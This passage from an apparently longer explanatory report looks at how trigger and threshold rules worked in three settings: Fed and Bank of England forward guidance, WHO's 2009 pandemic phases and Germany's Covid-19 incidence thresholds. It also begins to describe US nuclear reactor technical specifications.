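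The Bank of England's February *Inflation Report* (2014) traced the error to productivity. Almost half a million more people had found work since August, while output per worker had hardly improved. This was the weak-productivity case in Carney's argument, in which unemployment reaching 7 percent early should have meant that the economy had little spare capacity. But inflation had fallen to 2 percent, pay was growing slowly, and the committee estimated that spare capacity was still worth 1 to 1.5 percent of GDP. About half of it was the gap between actual unemployment and the rate the economy could sustain, which the Bank's staff had just revised down to between 6 and 6.5 percent. Most of the rest was people with jobs who wanted longer hours.

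The threshold worked despite the committee's error about productivity, as Carney had said it would. But the committee had also misjudged how much slack would remain at 7 percent unemployment, and the threshold, like the Fed's conditions, could not correct for that kind of error.

In the same February report, the committee replaced the threshold with a statement that it would try to use up the spare capacity over two to three years. It expected to raise the interest rate gradually when the time came, to a level well below the pre-crisis average of 5 percent. The committee had to estimate spare capacity itself, whereas anyone could look up the unemployment rate. The Independent pointed out that the Bank had never before published its estimate of spare capacity, and that nobody could confirm such an estimate in real time. In the third quarter of 2016, the midpoint of the committee's original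 forecast, unemployment was 4.8 percent and the Bank was cutting its rate after the Brexit vote. It first raised the rate in November 2017, when unemployment was 4.3 percent.

Carney denied that the policy had failed, and some evidence supports him. In a Reuters poll in January 2014, economists expected unemployment to reach 7 percent about 18 months earlier than they had previously forecast, but they expected the first rate increase only six months earlier, in the second quarter of 2015, so they had understood that 7 percent was not a trigger. Almost half of the businesses the Bank surveyed expected the rate to stay low for longer because of the guidance. Households paid much less attention. Only about a fifth could pick the guidance from a list, and while 23 percent said it had made them expect low rates for longer, 13 percent said it had made them expect an earlier rise.

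### "Or" and "and"

In August 2020, after a review of almost two years, the Fed revised its long-run strategy statement. Inflation had mostly run below its 2 percent goal since the financial crisis. Under the new strategy, called "flexible average inflation targeting", the Fed would respond to such a period by aiming for inflation moderately above 2 percent for some time. It would also respond only to "shortfalls" of employment from its maximum level, and no longer to "deviations" in either direction, so a strong labour market alone would not be a reason to raise rates.

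The Fed's rate-setting committee put this into practice in September 2020. It said that it expected to keep its rate near zero until three conditions held:

- the labour market had reached levels consistent with the committee's own assessment of maximum employment;
- inflation had risen to 2 percent;
- inflation was on track to moderately exceed 2 percent for some time.

The first condition has no number, and only the third involves a forecast. Officials preferred outcomes to forecasts because of their experience in the previous decade. Evans had put the natural rate of unemployment at 6 percent in 2011, but by 2019 unemployment was about 3.5 percent and inflation was still below 2 percent. Raising rates because a model predicted inflation at 5 percent unemployment would have needlessly reduced employment. Richard Clarida, the Fed's vice chair, argued that it was hard to justify raising rates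 based on a model alone, because the harm would be significant if the model was wrong and the Fed could respond later if it was right.

Minutes of the committee's April 2021 meeting show that some participants thought it important that policy would be based on observed progress, "not on uncertain economic forecasts". A couple of others worried that inflation might build up to unwelcome levels before it was evident enough to prompt a reaction. Interest rates take many months to affect prices, so if a central bank waits until inflation has arrived before raising them, inflation can persist for months before the increase takes effect.

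Twelve-month inflation passed 2 percent in March 2021 and reached 5 percent by October. In December, the Fed's rate-setting committee agreed that inflation had more than met the conditions for raising the rate, but kept the rate near zero because employment had not met them. It raised the rate in March 2022. By then inflation was 6.9 percent and unemployment 3.7 percent, according to Brookings' *The Federal Reserve's monetary policy framework review* (2024), and the Fed had to raise its rate above 5 percent by July 2023.

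William English, former head of the Fed's monetary affairs division, and Brian Sack, former head of the New York Fed's markets group, compare the Fed's 2012 and 2020 conditions in *Challenges Around the Fed's Monetary Policy Framework and Its Implementation* (2024). They attribute much of the delay to the 2020 guidance, which stopped applying only when employment and inflation had both met their conditions. The 2012 guidance stopped applying when either unemployment or projected inflation crossed its threshold.

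| State of the economy | 2012 guidance | 2020 guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither condition met | No rise | No rise |
| Only the employment condition met | Fed free to raise | No rise |
| Only the inflation condition met | Fed free to raise | No rise |
| Both conditions met | Fed free to raise | Fed free to raise |

English and Sack then ask how far each promise could pull the interest rate from what the economy would normally call for. They measure this against a formula known as the balanced-approach rule:

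rate = r* + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 2(u* − u)

Here π is inflation, u is unemployment and u* is the natural rate of unemployment. The neutral real rate, r*, is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. The formula gives a higher rate when inflation is high or unemployment is low.

In spring 2014, when unemployment fell below 6.5 percent, inflation without food and energy was about 1.4 percent, and typical estimates were 2 percent for r* and 5.5 percent for u*. With these rough figures, the formula gives 2 + 1.4 − 0.3 − 2, or about 1.1 percent. The Fed's rate was near zero, so the gap was about one percentage point, as English and Sack also report. In early 2022, the same measure of inflation was about 5.4 percent and unemployment was 3.8 percent, with estimates of 0.5 percent for r* and 4 percent for u*. The formula gives 0.5 + 5.4 + 1.7 + 0.4, or 8 percent,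 and English and Sack put the gap at about eight percentage points.

The 2012 guidance limited the gap because it stopped applying if inflation was likely to be too high, however high unemployment was. At the most extreme point it covered, with unemployment at 6.5 percent and inflation at 2.5 percent, the formula gives about 2.75 percent. The 2020 guidance set no limit on how far inflation could rise while the committee waited for employment to recover. English and Sack recommend that any future guidance include a condition that caps the gap.

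They do not think the committee was obviously reckless in 2020. Prices of swaps that track the expected path of the Fed's rate hardly moved when it issued the guidance, because investors already expected rates near zero for years. Inflation swap prices implied inflation below the Fed's target in each of the next five years. Bond dealers surveyed by the New York Fed saw only a 14 percent chance that consumer price inflation would average more than 2.5 percent over five years. The committee's median projection had the economy reaching full employment and 2 percent inflation at about the same time, roughly three years later. If that had happened, requiring both conditions would have had the same effect as requiring either one.

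With its old numbers, the 2012 unemployment threshold would have released the Fed from its commitment in February 2021, when the government reported that unemployment had fallen to 6.3 percent. The inflation threshold would have been crossed later because it used projected inflation, and as late as June 2021 the committee's median projections for 2022 and 2023 were only slightly above 2 percent. Those projections would have missed the rise in inflation. The 2020 condition used actual inflation, which did show the rise, but the Fed had promised not to act until the employment condition was met as well.

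### The escape clause nobody used

The Fed could have raised rates without breaking its word, because the guidance described what the committee "expects", which could change. In each statement, the committee also said it would be prepared to adjust its policy if risks emerged that could impede its goals. English and Sack note that this sentence was boilerplate and appeared far from the guidance.

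At the paper's presentation at a Brookings conference, the economist David Wilcox said that the committee owed the public an explanation for never using this clause. According to *General Discussion* (2024), English thought the committee had feared that abandoning its guidance would make future guidance less effective, and had believed it could catch up later by raising rates faster. David Romer thought the committee had been unwilling to give up a hot labour market, even with high inflation. The December 2021 minutes show that some participants raised the possibility of acting before employment reached its maximum if inflation pressures became persistent enough, but the committee did not act on it at that meeting.

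In *Did the Federal Reserve's 2020 Policy Framework Limit Its Response to Inflation?*, Christina Romer and David Romer (2024) read the Fed's statements, minutes and leading officials' speeches from 2020 to 2022 to find out which changes had slowed the Fed's response. They conclude that the two most famous changes did not. Average inflation targeting did not matter because by May 2021 inflation had averaged 3.8 percent a year since August 2020, so there was nothing left to make up. The switch to "shortfalls" in employment did not matter because officials did not think employment had exceeded its maximum.

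They blame the refusal to act on forecasts and, above all, how ambitiously officials had come to interpret maximum employment. In September 2021, John Williams, president of the New York Fed, said in a speech that demand for workers was very high but that there was still "a long way to go" to maximum employment. In December, with unemployment at 4.2 percent, several participants thought the labour market had already largely reached it, but the committee waited three more months. Because the condition had no number, nobody outside the committee could show that the economy had met it.

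English and Sack and the Romers therefore agree that the guidance delayed the Fed but propose different remedies. English and Sack would keep strong guidance but write better conditions. The Romers would use explicit guidance sparingly, because a central bank that has issued it needs a stronger reason to change course. Others at the conference doubted that the framework had made so much difference. Bernanke asked whether the Fed would have moved much sooner under its old strategy, since it would have waited out inflation that came from supply problems and looked temporary. David Romer replied that by late September 2021 the economy was clearly heading for maximum employment and inflation showed no sign of falling below 2 percent, so the Fed would almost surely have raised rates earlier.

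The evidence favours Romer on the autumn of 2021, when the committee's minutes contain almost no discussion of a near-term rate rise. The evidence for Romer's view is weaker for the summer, when the Fed's staff and nearly all private forecasters expected inflation to fade. Evans (2024) still defends the 2020 framework as "complete and flexible", although he said in 2022 that the Fed entered its round of rate rises "wrong-footed".

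The Romers also tested the belief that a very strong labour market is safe. They found six periods since 1967 in which the Fed's staff had forecast unemployment at least half a point below the natural rate for the coming year. Inflation followed all four that began before 1990, and a stock market boom and bust followed the one in the late 1990s. Only 2017–2018 ended without trouble. The Romers warn that their natural-rate estimates for the early decades, made with hindsight, may exaggerate the link. Even so, the committee had based its conditions largely on 2017–2018, the most benign of the six periods.

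### What a threshold is taken to mean

The dispute over maximum employment illustrates a problem that Boneva and colleagues identified in their model of a central bank stuck at the zero lower bound. They simulated a slump in which output falls 7.5 percent below normal and new shocks keep arriving, then compared each policy's losses with those of an ideal central bank that could bind itself to any plan. A bank that makes no promise has losses 4.1 times the ideal bank's, and one that promises low rates for the best fixed number of quarters has losses 4.0 times as large. The best threshold for output lowers the ratio to 1.6, and the best threshold for inflation lowers it to 1.5.

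Thresholds have an advantage over dates only because the economy can develop in unexpected ways. Without surprises, the two would amount to the same promise. An inflation threshold set at normal inflation does almost no better than no promise, and the best threshold is 0.75 percentage points a quarter above normal.

Which indicator works better as a threshold depends on the kind of economic shock. In the basic model, where sudden increases in firms' costs last only one quarter, inflation and output thresholds do about equally well. When Boneva and colleagues made cost increases more persistent, the inflation threshold did better, and its best value fell to 0.5. Under an inflation threshold, a rise in costs alone can end the promise. The Federal Reserve's 2020 guidance lacked this feature, and a series of cost increases followed.

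Boneva and colleagues use a version of the model with no surprises to show why the bank must explain how it will apply the number. Without any promise, the bank would raise its rate in period 4. It announces that it will keep the rate at zero subject to a threshold of 1.75 percent for the output gap. People could read this in at least three ways:

- the output gap must never exceed 1.75 percent while the rate is at zero, which allows the bank to wait until period 5;
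- the bank will wait until the gap has exceeded 1.75 percent, if only slightly, which means period 6;
- the gap must exceed 1.75 percent in every period before the rise, which means period 7.

The bank cannot choose a reading of the threshold as it goes along, because the gap depends on when people expect a rate rise. Suppose they expect one in period 5. When that period comes, the bank could wait one more period without the gap crossing 1.75 percent. But if people had expected the longer wait, they would have spent more from the start, and the gap would have crossed the threshold in periods 3 and 4. Boneva and colleagues therefore make the reading part of the promise. They assume the first reading and choose the longest wait it allows.

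Even with a threshold, a central bank has some temptation to break its promise to keep rates low. One paper suggests in a footnote that the bank could in theory sell contracts that would cost it money if it raised its rate before inflation reached the threshold. The Fed and the Bank of England relied on their reputations instead. In 2021, concern for its reputation probably helped keep the Fed committed to a promise it should have dropped.

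### The revision of 2025

Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair, announced a new framework on 22 August 2025. It removed the plan to make up for low inflation by aiming above 2 percent afterwards, the word "shortfalls", and language that treated the zero lower bound as a defining feature of the economy. The new text still says that employment can sometimes exceed estimates of its maximum without endangering price stability, but Powell added that the Fed would probably need to act pre-emptively if a tight labour market did threaten it.

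English and Sack had recommended the first two changes a year earlier. The Romers had wanted to keep the make-up strategy for times when the rate is stuck near zero, and they had found that neither provision slowed the Fed in 2021. Powell's remark about acting early comes closer to what the Romers thought had gone wrong. FedFin's *Monetary Policy for Modern Times* (2025), a consultancy's brief, dismisses the new framework as little different from the old one.

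The committee put the conditions joined by "and" in its post-meeting statements, not in the framework, and dropped them in January 2022. A future committee could write similar conditions at any meeting without changing the framework.

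## What happened to pandemic plans that used triggers?

In June 2009, the World Health Organization raised its influenza alert to the highest level. Many governments had built their pandemic plans around that alert scale, but they had prepared for a far deadlier disease than the one that arrived. In April 2021, Germany's parliament passed a law that automatically closed shops and schools when Covid-19 infections reached a set level. Four months later, the government abandoned infection thresholds because vaccination had reduced the share of infected people who needed hospital care.

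### Six phases, defined by spread

An influenza pandemic begins when an animal virus to which most people have no immunity starts to spread easily from person to person. This happened three times in the twentieth century, and the pandemic of 1918–19 killed 20 to 50 million people. Nobody can predict when the next one will start, so governments can't tie their plans to a date. WHO published its first global plan in 1999 and revised it in 2005 and 2009. In the 2005 version, WHO recommended actions for each phase of a developing pandemic and expected this approach to bring "greater predictability" and better coordination between countries.

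An independent committee reviewed the response to the 2009 pandemic in WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), which reproduces the 2009 version of the scale. In simplified form it was:

| Phase | What has happened | Main action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No animal influenza virus is known to have infected people | Write and rehearse plans |
| 2 | An animal virus has infected people | Write and rehearse plans |
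| 3 | The virus causes scattered cases or small clusters, without sustained spread between people | Write and rehearse plans |
| 4 | The virus spreads between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community | Contain it at the source |
| 5 | It has caused sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region | Affected countries carry out their pandemic plans and others get ready |
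| 6 | It has also done so in a country in another region | As in phase 5 |

The indicator was how, and how widely, the virus was spreading, regardless of how ill it made people. The six phases came with only three different instructions, one for phases 1 to 3, one for phase 4, and one for phases 5 and 6.

WHO's Director-General decided which pandemic phase the world was in, with advice from a panel of outside experts called the Emergency Committee. A new phase did not legally oblige any government to act, so whether it was a trigger depended on each country's plan. WHO staff examined 119 national plans and found that 68 percent were organised around the phases. WHO's 2009 guidance listed national tasks by phase, including monitoring school absences and hospital occupancy in phases 5 and 6. Only 8 percent of countries had tested their plans in an exercise.

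Most planners had H5N1 bird flu in mind, which had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from one person to another. If it began to spread easily between people, planners could assume that it would kill very large numbers, and they could also hope to catch it early and stamp it out. The scale rested on a prediction that if a new influenza virus reached the upper phases, the virus would be very dangerous, but the scale didn't need a forecast of when that would happen.

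### From the first alert to phase 6

Mexico detected unusual outbreaks of flu-like illness in February and March 2009. In mid-April, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) identified a new H1N1 influenza virus in two Californian children. By 23 April, laboratories in Canada and the United States had found the same virus in the Mexican patients. Mexico began closing schools around its capital the next day, while the world was still officially in phase 3.

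The Emergency Committee first met on 25 April. On its advice Margaret Chan, WHO's Director-General, declared an international public health emergency, a legal step separate from the phases. The committee wanted more information before it recommended a higher phase. WHO published its latest definitions of the phases that same day, so most governments were using plans based on the 2005 version.

Two days later, Chan moved the scale to phase 4. The main action planned for that phase was rapid containment, which meant trying to stop an outbreak with antiviral drugs and quarantine. Modellers had estimated that this could work only within about three weeks of the virus starting to spread. At the same meeting, the committee advised that containment was no longer possible because travellers had already carried the virus to Canada, Spain and the United Kingdom. The plan therefore triggered containment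 too late for it to work. WHO instead sent the three million courses of antivirals it had stockpiled for containment to 72 countries to treat patients.

Phase 5 followed on 29 April, taking the scale from 3 to 5 in four days. Chan consulted only the committee's three officers, who agreed that the virus had already met the definition. The reviewers later criticised WHO for leaving out the other members.

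WHO then took six weeks to move to phase 6, its highest alert level. By 9 June, 73 countries had reported 26,563 confirmed cases, but imported cases did not count towards the definition. WHO needed evidence of sustained spread within communities in a second region, and the reviewers concluded that it waited until the evidence was undeniable. Meanwhile, WHO official Keiji Fukuda told journalists that a move to phase 6 would mean the virus had spread further, not that people were getting sicker. On 11 June the Emergency Committee unanimously recommended phase 6. Chan announced the pandemic and said in the same speech that it seemed to be of moderate severity and that most patients recovered quickly, often without medical care.

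The phases had the largest practical effect where money or orders depended on them. Some governments had signed advance contracts with vaccine makers that took effect when WHO declared phase 6. The first doses were ready in late September. By the time vaccine was plentiful, the public in some countries had lost interest, and trials had shown that most people needed one dose rather than two. As a result, some governments were left with stocks they couldn't use. Many poorer countries had little or no vaccine.

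Elsewhere the effect varied. The United Kingdom activated its plan when it confirmed its first cases on 27 April, without waiting for phase 5. Some other governments launched their responses when the global phase changed, although they had no cases. Countries that the virus reached early thought WHO had declared the phases too late, while some that it reached later thought WHO had declared them too early. Both could be right, because one global indicator cannot be well timed for both a country in the middle of its outbreak and one whose outbreak is months away.

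### Why nobody could say how severe it was

WHO did consider including severity. In consultations in 2008, experts discussed using the case fatality rate, the share of people with the disease who die of it. They expected early figures to be unreliable and the true rates to differ between countries. The early figures in 2009 were indeed unreliable. According to WHO's count of 18 May, Mexico had 68 deaths among 3,103 confirmed cases (2.2 percent), while the United States had 5 deaths among 5,123 cases (0.1 percent) from the same virus. Much of the gap probably came from who was tested, since counting mostly people ill enough to reach a hospital misses mild cases and makes a disease look deadlier than it is.

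In 2007 the US CDC introduced the Pandemic Severity Index, which sorted pandemics into five categories by case fatality rate, from below 0.1 percent to 2 percent or more, and advised longer school closures in the higher categories. Mexico's fatality rate would have put the 2009 virus in the top category and the American rate in the bottom one, so the index could not guide anyone in the weeks when schools had to decide whether to close. On 1 May 2009 the CDC advised schools with a confirmed case to consider closing for up to two weeks. It withdrew the advice on 5 May, when the illness looked no worse than seasonal influenza, but by then schools had sent home hundreds of thousands of pupils. The CDC later replaced the index with a framework that scores both how easily a virus spreads and how ill it makes people, and that allows for a rough early assessment followed by a better one.

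Severity remained uncertain for months. A study of 899 hospital patients in Mexico found that 58 had become critically ill, and 41 percent of those had died. As late as August, the US president's science advisers published a scenario with 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The midpoint was about five times too high. Governments had to order vaccine before then, because it took about five months to produce. A trigger that required a reliable estimate of severity would have come too late for vaccine orders. This is the best argument for defining the phases by spread. The argument is much weaker for school closures, which a government can order within days and which do a lot of harm if the disease is mild.

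### What the reviewers found

The WHO review committee concluded that the phase structure was "needlessly complex", with more stages than distinct responses. It thought that the phases were useful for planning but poorly suited to running a response, and that some countries had used them for both. It recommended a simpler scale, perhaps with three phases, and wanted WHO to develop measures of severity and practise using them in ordinary influenza seasons. It wanted governments to consider severity when they decided what to do, but did not want severity in the definition of a pandemic.

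The reviewers also investigated an accusation that WHO had changed its definition so that it could declare a pandemic. Until 4 May 2009, a page on its website described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO staff deleted the phrase that day without announcing the change. The reviewers accepted that earlier plans had mentioned severity. The 1999 plan described serious illness and death as likely in at least one part of the population, and the 2005 plan listed severity as one factor that could be considered when changing phases. They found that the 2009 wording came from a long effort to clarify the definitions, and they found no evidence that vaccine makers had influenced any decision.

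WHO had made the suspicion worse by keeping the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret until August 2010. Five members and one adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest, but WHO considered none serious enough to exclude anyone. Because declaring phase 6 brought contracts into force, people had good reason to ask who was making the declaration and on what grounds. The secrecy might have gone unnoticed if the phases had only been descriptive.

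WHO issued new guidance, *Pandemic Influenza Risk Management*, in May 2013. In the 2017 edition, *Pandemic Influenza Risk Management Guidance*, WHO concedes that its earlier planning guidance was "overly rigid", and that countries had prepared for a severe pandemic and appeared unable to adapt adequately to a more moderate one. Governments in the Americas had reached a similar view at a meeting in September 2009, finding that the measures they had planned for H5N1 did not entirely fit a milder virus that spread faster. These are judgements by the people who ran the response. Nobody has compared countries that tied their plans to the phases with similar countries that did not, and the same national reviews agree that having some kind of plan helped.

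The 2013 guidance has four global phases: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. They describe the average state of the world, and WHO "uncoupled" them from what any country should do. Each government is supposed to assess the risk at home, including severity, and act on it. WHO explained that during the alert phase one country might be fighting an outbreak while another was still preparing. WHO's *Guidance for pandemic preparedness* advises planning for several scenarios, because no one can predict severity beforehand, and choosing measures that can be scaled up or down.

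This removed the mismatch between a global number and local conditions, but it also removed the predictability that WHO had wanted in 2005, because governments can no longer tell from the phase what their neighbours will do. One trigger remains, since the Director-General can still declare a pandemic separately from the phases, and WHO notes that this may bring legal or contractual agreements into effect. Contracts like those that caused so much suspicion in 2009 could therefore be triggered the same way again.

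### Fifty cases per 100,000

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Germany used a local indicator, the seven-day incidence, which is the number of new reported infections per 100,000 inhabitants over seven days. The Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency, published it daily for every district, and it varied widely between districts. On one day in February 2021, it was 48.5 in Berlin and 294 in the Bavarian district of Tirschenreuth.

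*Germany physical distancing policies and epidemiology from January 2020* (Xi and Alvarez, 2023) explains that Germany's 16 states are responsible for health policy. The federal government therefore had to negotiate most restrictions with them. In May 2020, after the first wave, the two sides agreed that a district should bring back restrictions if its incidence rose above 50. The Local's *How (and why) Germany tightened its target for lifting lockdown restrictions* reports that Helge Braun, Chancellor Angela Merkel's chief of staff, was among those who wanted a threshold of 35. The states thought that was too low and pushed for 50.

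Politicians justified the threshold of 50 by the capacity of local health offices to trace contacts. When someone tests positive, the office finds out whom that person has met and tells those people to stay at home before they infect others. The governments had agreed that an office should have at least five tracers for every 20,000 inhabitants. At an incidence of 50, such a team receives ten new cases a week, two for each tracer, and each case can mean a dozen or more phone calls. Once cases arrive faster than the team can handle them, contacts go unwarned and infect more people, and control of the epidemic starts to slip. The exact number had a weaker basis than this reasoning, since some offices had more staff or better software than others.

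In November 2020, the Bundestag, the federal parliament, put both numbers into the Infection Protection Act. The act required the authorities to take "broad-based" measures above 35 and "comprehensive" ones above 50. The states still chose the measures, so these were thresholds and not triggers. They didn't prevent the second wave. National incidence climbed to nearly 200 shortly before Christmas, and most shops and schools had closed by then.

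### From 50 to 35, and on to 100

In the winter of 2020–21, German political leaders said for weeks that reopening could begin once incidence fell below 50. On 10 February 2021, with the figure approaching that level, Merkel and the state premiers announced that shops, museums and galleries would have to wait for a stable incidence below 35, though hairdressers could open on 1 March. To many people, it looked as if the government had unfairly changed the target.

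The government answered that the facts had changed. A more contagious variant, first found in Britain, was spreading in Germany, and officials feared that reopening at 50 would let it start a third wave. Merkel called 35 a precautionary number. She could also point out that it was already in the law, though only as a threshold for imposing restrictions, since the law contained no number for lifting them.

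The variant was a partly convincing reason to lower the threshold from 50 to 35. If each infected person infects more others, a district at 50 will lose control of its outbreak sooner, so there is a case for starting lower. But that didn't establish how much lower. Health offices could trace about as many contacts as before, and the figure of 35 came from a negotiation nine months earlier, before anyone had heard of the variant. Tobias Kurth, an epidemiologist at the Charité hospital in Berlin, told The Local that there was "no scientific evidence for an incidence of 35, 50, or any other target". Many other scientists wanted a figure below 10.

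The government's next decision hurt its case more. On 3 March, with the variant gaining ground and incidence no longer falling, Merkel and the premiers agreed to let shops open fully below an incidence of 50 and by appointment up to 100. The facts offered as grounds for a stricter threshold in February were stronger in March, yet the leaders loosened it. Most likely, the public and the state governments had run out of patience with the lockdown. A government can legitimately consider that, but it has nothing to do with the capacity to trace contacts.

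The March agreement also included an "emergency brake" that was to restore the earlier restrictions in any region where incidence stayed above 100 for three days. Incidence passed 100 across much of the country within weeks, and several state governments softened the brake or allowed exceptions to it. The federal government then asked parliament to write the brake into national law.

### How the emergency brake worked

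The Bundestag passed the law on 21 April 2021 and the restrictions took effect on 24 April. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *FAQ on the new Protection against Infections Act* (2021) describes how it worked in each district:

| Seven-day incidence | Main consequences |
| --- | --- |
| Above 100 | A household may meet one other person; curfew from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.; restaurants sell takeaways only; leisure and cultural venues close; most shops admit only customers with an appointment and a negative test; schools teach in alternating groups |
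| Above 150 | Those shops may only hand over goods ordered in advance |
| Above 165 | Schools and day-care centres close, apart from emergency childcare and, where states allow it, final-year classes |

Food shops, pharmacies and some other essential shops stayed open throughout. The restrictions began two days after a district had spent three consecutive days above an incidence of 100, and ended two days after it had spent five consecutive working days below it. A district that was above 100 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday closed its restaurants on Friday. If its incidence then stayed below 100 from a Monday through Friday, they could reopen on Sunday, provided the state had no stricter rule. Requiring more days to lift the restrictions than to impose them kept districts from switching back and forth when their incidence was around 100.

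This was a trigger in the strict sense, because it took effect without a decision by any mayor or state premier, and none of them could override it. States could still impose stricter rules. The arrangement was to lapse on 30 June.

The ministry gave two reasons for the threshold of 100. It was double the figure of 50 already in the law, and experience had shown that above 100 the health offices could no longer trace contacts effectively. Politicians had also cited the limits of contact tracing to justify 50. Both claims could be true if tracing becomes difficult at 50 and collapses by 100, but then the limits of tracing don't determine which threshold to choose. The threshold of 165 for schools had a weaker justification. The government's draft had set 200, and the governing parties settled on 165 during the parliamentary debate, when national incidence happened to be close to that.

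The rule also had a weakness in small districts. In a town of 50,000 people, 51 new infections in a week put the incidence above 100. A single outbreak at a meat plant could cause that many, and because each case stays in the seven-day total for a week, cases reported on one day could meet the three-day condition without any further spread. The May 2020 agreement had let authorities confine restrictions to the affected site after such an outbreak, but the 2021 trigger used only the district's total.

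### The case for a number everyone can look up

Supporters of the law defended it mainly as a way to end disputes. In the German Federal Government's *Nationwide emergency brake passed* (2021), Olaf Scholz, then finance minister, told parliament that something now had to happen above the threshold of 100 "everywhere in Germany". The government also hoped that uniform rules would be easier to understand and so win more support. Merkel argued that federal, state and local authorities needed to work together better than they recently had.

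For months, Germany's chancellor and 16 state premiers had met every few weeks to bargain over restrictions, and voters could not tell which rules would apply after the next meeting. After 24 April, anyone could look up their district's infection figure and work out whether the school would be open on Monday. The public could not check the Fed's "maximum employment" or the Bank of England's "spare capacity" in this way.

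The threshold alone did not settle the quarrels. The March agreement had the same threshold of 100 and the same three-day rule as the April law, but state governments got round it. The April law was federal and took the decision out of their hands. The arguments continued in the Bundestag, where members fought over the curfew and the threshold for schools, and then in the courts. In November 2021, months after the law had lapsed, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the contact limits, the curfew and the school closures. It judged them by what lawmakers could have known in April and did not assess whether they had worked.

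### Did the brake slow the epidemic?

National incidence peaked at about 169 on 26 April, two days after the restrictions began. It fell below 100 in mid-May and to about 35 by the end of the month. Researchers who compared infections before and after 24 April, by state and by age group, associated the brake with a continuing fall in daily cases. Some states had imposed similar contact limits earlier, so the researchers could compare a uniform national policy with differing local ones.

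The timing makes it hard to credit the brake with the initial fall in cases. People usually develop symptoms several days after infection, then need a test and a report, and the seven-day total smooths the figures further. Reported incidence peaked on 26 April, so infections had probably peaked around the middle of the month, before the brake existed. Defenders can reply that states had begun to tighten their rules in anticipation, and that people grew more careful while parliament debated. Both are plausible, but so are other causes, including vaccination, warmer weather and the twice-weekly tests that schools had started to give pupils. Comparing districts just above and just below 100 would be more persuasive in principle, but the states kept restrictions of their own below 100, so the two groups often lived under similar rules.

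Evidence from 2020 on the individual measures is mixed. A comparison of German regions in the first wave found that contact limits, compulsory masks and school closures each substantially slowed infections, while closing non-essential shops had no additional effect. Economists later compared the 16 states, which take their school holidays at different times. They found no significant effect of the summer or autumn closures on infections among children or adults, and no rise when pupils returned at full capacity after the summer. Holidays differ from term-time closures because families travel, and both studies concern earlier variants. Still, they suggest that school closures, whose trigger in the brake had the least reasoning behind its number, were also among the measures with the least certain benefit.

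### When a case stopped meaning what it had

At the Bundestag debate in April, Jens Spahn, the health minister, called intensive care capacity "the hardest currency in this pandemic". The law measured infections instead, because they rise first and hospital patients follow. That works for as long as a given number of infections leads to roughly the same number of patients:

weekly hospital admissions per 100,000 = seven-day incidence × share of reported cases who need hospital

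Suppose that 8 percent of reported cases need hospital treatment. An incidence of 50 weekly cases per 100,000 people then produces 4 admissions a week per 100,000. If vaccination cuts the share to 2 percent, the same incidence produces 1 admission, and it takes an incidence of 200 to produce 4. These percentages are only illustrative, but vaccination did lower the share in Germany, which first vaccinated the elderly, who had been by far the most likely to need a hospital. About 7 percent of the population was fully vaccinated when the brake took effect, and nearly 60 percent was by late August.

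If the government had only raised the threshold, the new number would soon have been wrong as well, because the share of cases needing hospital treatment was still changing as more people received vaccines and the new Delta variant spread. In August 2021 the cabinet decided to make hospital admissions the main indicator. Carter's *Future corona measures to depend on hospitalisation rate, cabinet decides* quotes Spahn as saying that the 50 in the law "has had its day". Armin Laschet, a state premier who was running to succeed Merkel, said that 50 was no longer the same as a year earlier because so many people had been vaccinated.

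This time officials had a much stronger answer to the charge of moving the goalposts than they had in February. They could explain which link had broken and why, and they replaced the indicator with one closer to what they wanted to prevent. The emergency brake had already lapsed on 30 June, as the law required, so its thresholds never applied in a largely vaccinated country. The older thresholds of 35 and 50 had no expiry date and stayed in the law until the Bundestag removed them in September.

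The new law required the states to look mainly at Covid-19 hospital admissions per 100,000 inhabitants over seven days, and also at intensive care capacity and vaccination. Each state set its own thresholds, which replaced the uniform national trigger. In November 2021, as cases rose sharply, Merkel and the premiers agreed on common thresholds of 3, 6 and 9 for the admission rate. Above 3, a state was to allow only vaccinated or recovered people into restaurants and events. Above 6, those people would also need a negative test in some places. Above 9, the state was to consider tougher measures.

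Hospital admissions measure harm better than infections do, but more slowly. Patients reach hospital a week or more after they catch the virus, and hospitals often reported admissions late, so the first figure published for any day was well below the final one. The Robert Koch Institute had to publish estimates of the final figures. Eight days after the governments agreed on the thresholds of 3, 6 and 9, the German air force was flying intensive care patients out of Bavaria because hospitals there had run out of room.

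## How do reactor technical specifications work, and who changes their limits?

The Atomic Energy Act requires every operating licence for a US nuclear reactor to include technical specifications, which set limits on the plant's operation. The owner can't change these limits unless the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, agrees. In August 2012, the owner of the Millstone plant in Connecticut had to shut down a reactor because the seawater that cooled it had become warmer than its limit allowed. In April 2014, the NRC raised that temperature limit by 5 °F at the owner's request.

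### What the specifications contain

Section 50.36 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.36) sets out the categories. NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011) lists them, and four matter most here:

- Safety limits protect the physical barriers that keep radioactive material in. An operator that exceeds one must shut the reactor down and needs the NRC's permission to restart it.
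- Limiting safety system settings are the values at which automatic equipment acts, for example by shutting the reactor down, before the plant reaches a safety limit.
- Limiting conditions for operation are the lowest performance of equipment with which the reactor may keep running normally.
- Surveillance requirements are the tests and inspections that show whether the plant meets the other limits, and how often the operator must do them.

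In a typical Westinghouse reactor, the cooling water is normally at a pressure of about 2,235 pounds per square inch (psi). The reactor shuts down automatically if the pressure reaches about 2,385 psi, and the safety limit is about 2,735 psi. The 350 psi between the shutdown point and the safety limit has to cover instrument errors and any further rise in pressure before the shutdown takes effect. This is the same r × L margin as in the tyre example, except that L is a matter of seconds and engineers can calculate r from the physics of the plant.

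Operators deal with limiting conditions far more often than with safety limits, because pumps and valves break. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, an operator that doesn't meet a condition must shut the reactor down or "follow any remedial action permitted by the technical specifications" until it does. These thresholds are triggers, since plant staff can't decide whether a fault is serious enough to act on. But the trigger usually starts a countdown, and the operator shuts down only if time runs out. Shutting down changes temperatures and pressures throughout the plant and relies on cooling systems, which may include the faulty part.

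### Working back from an accident

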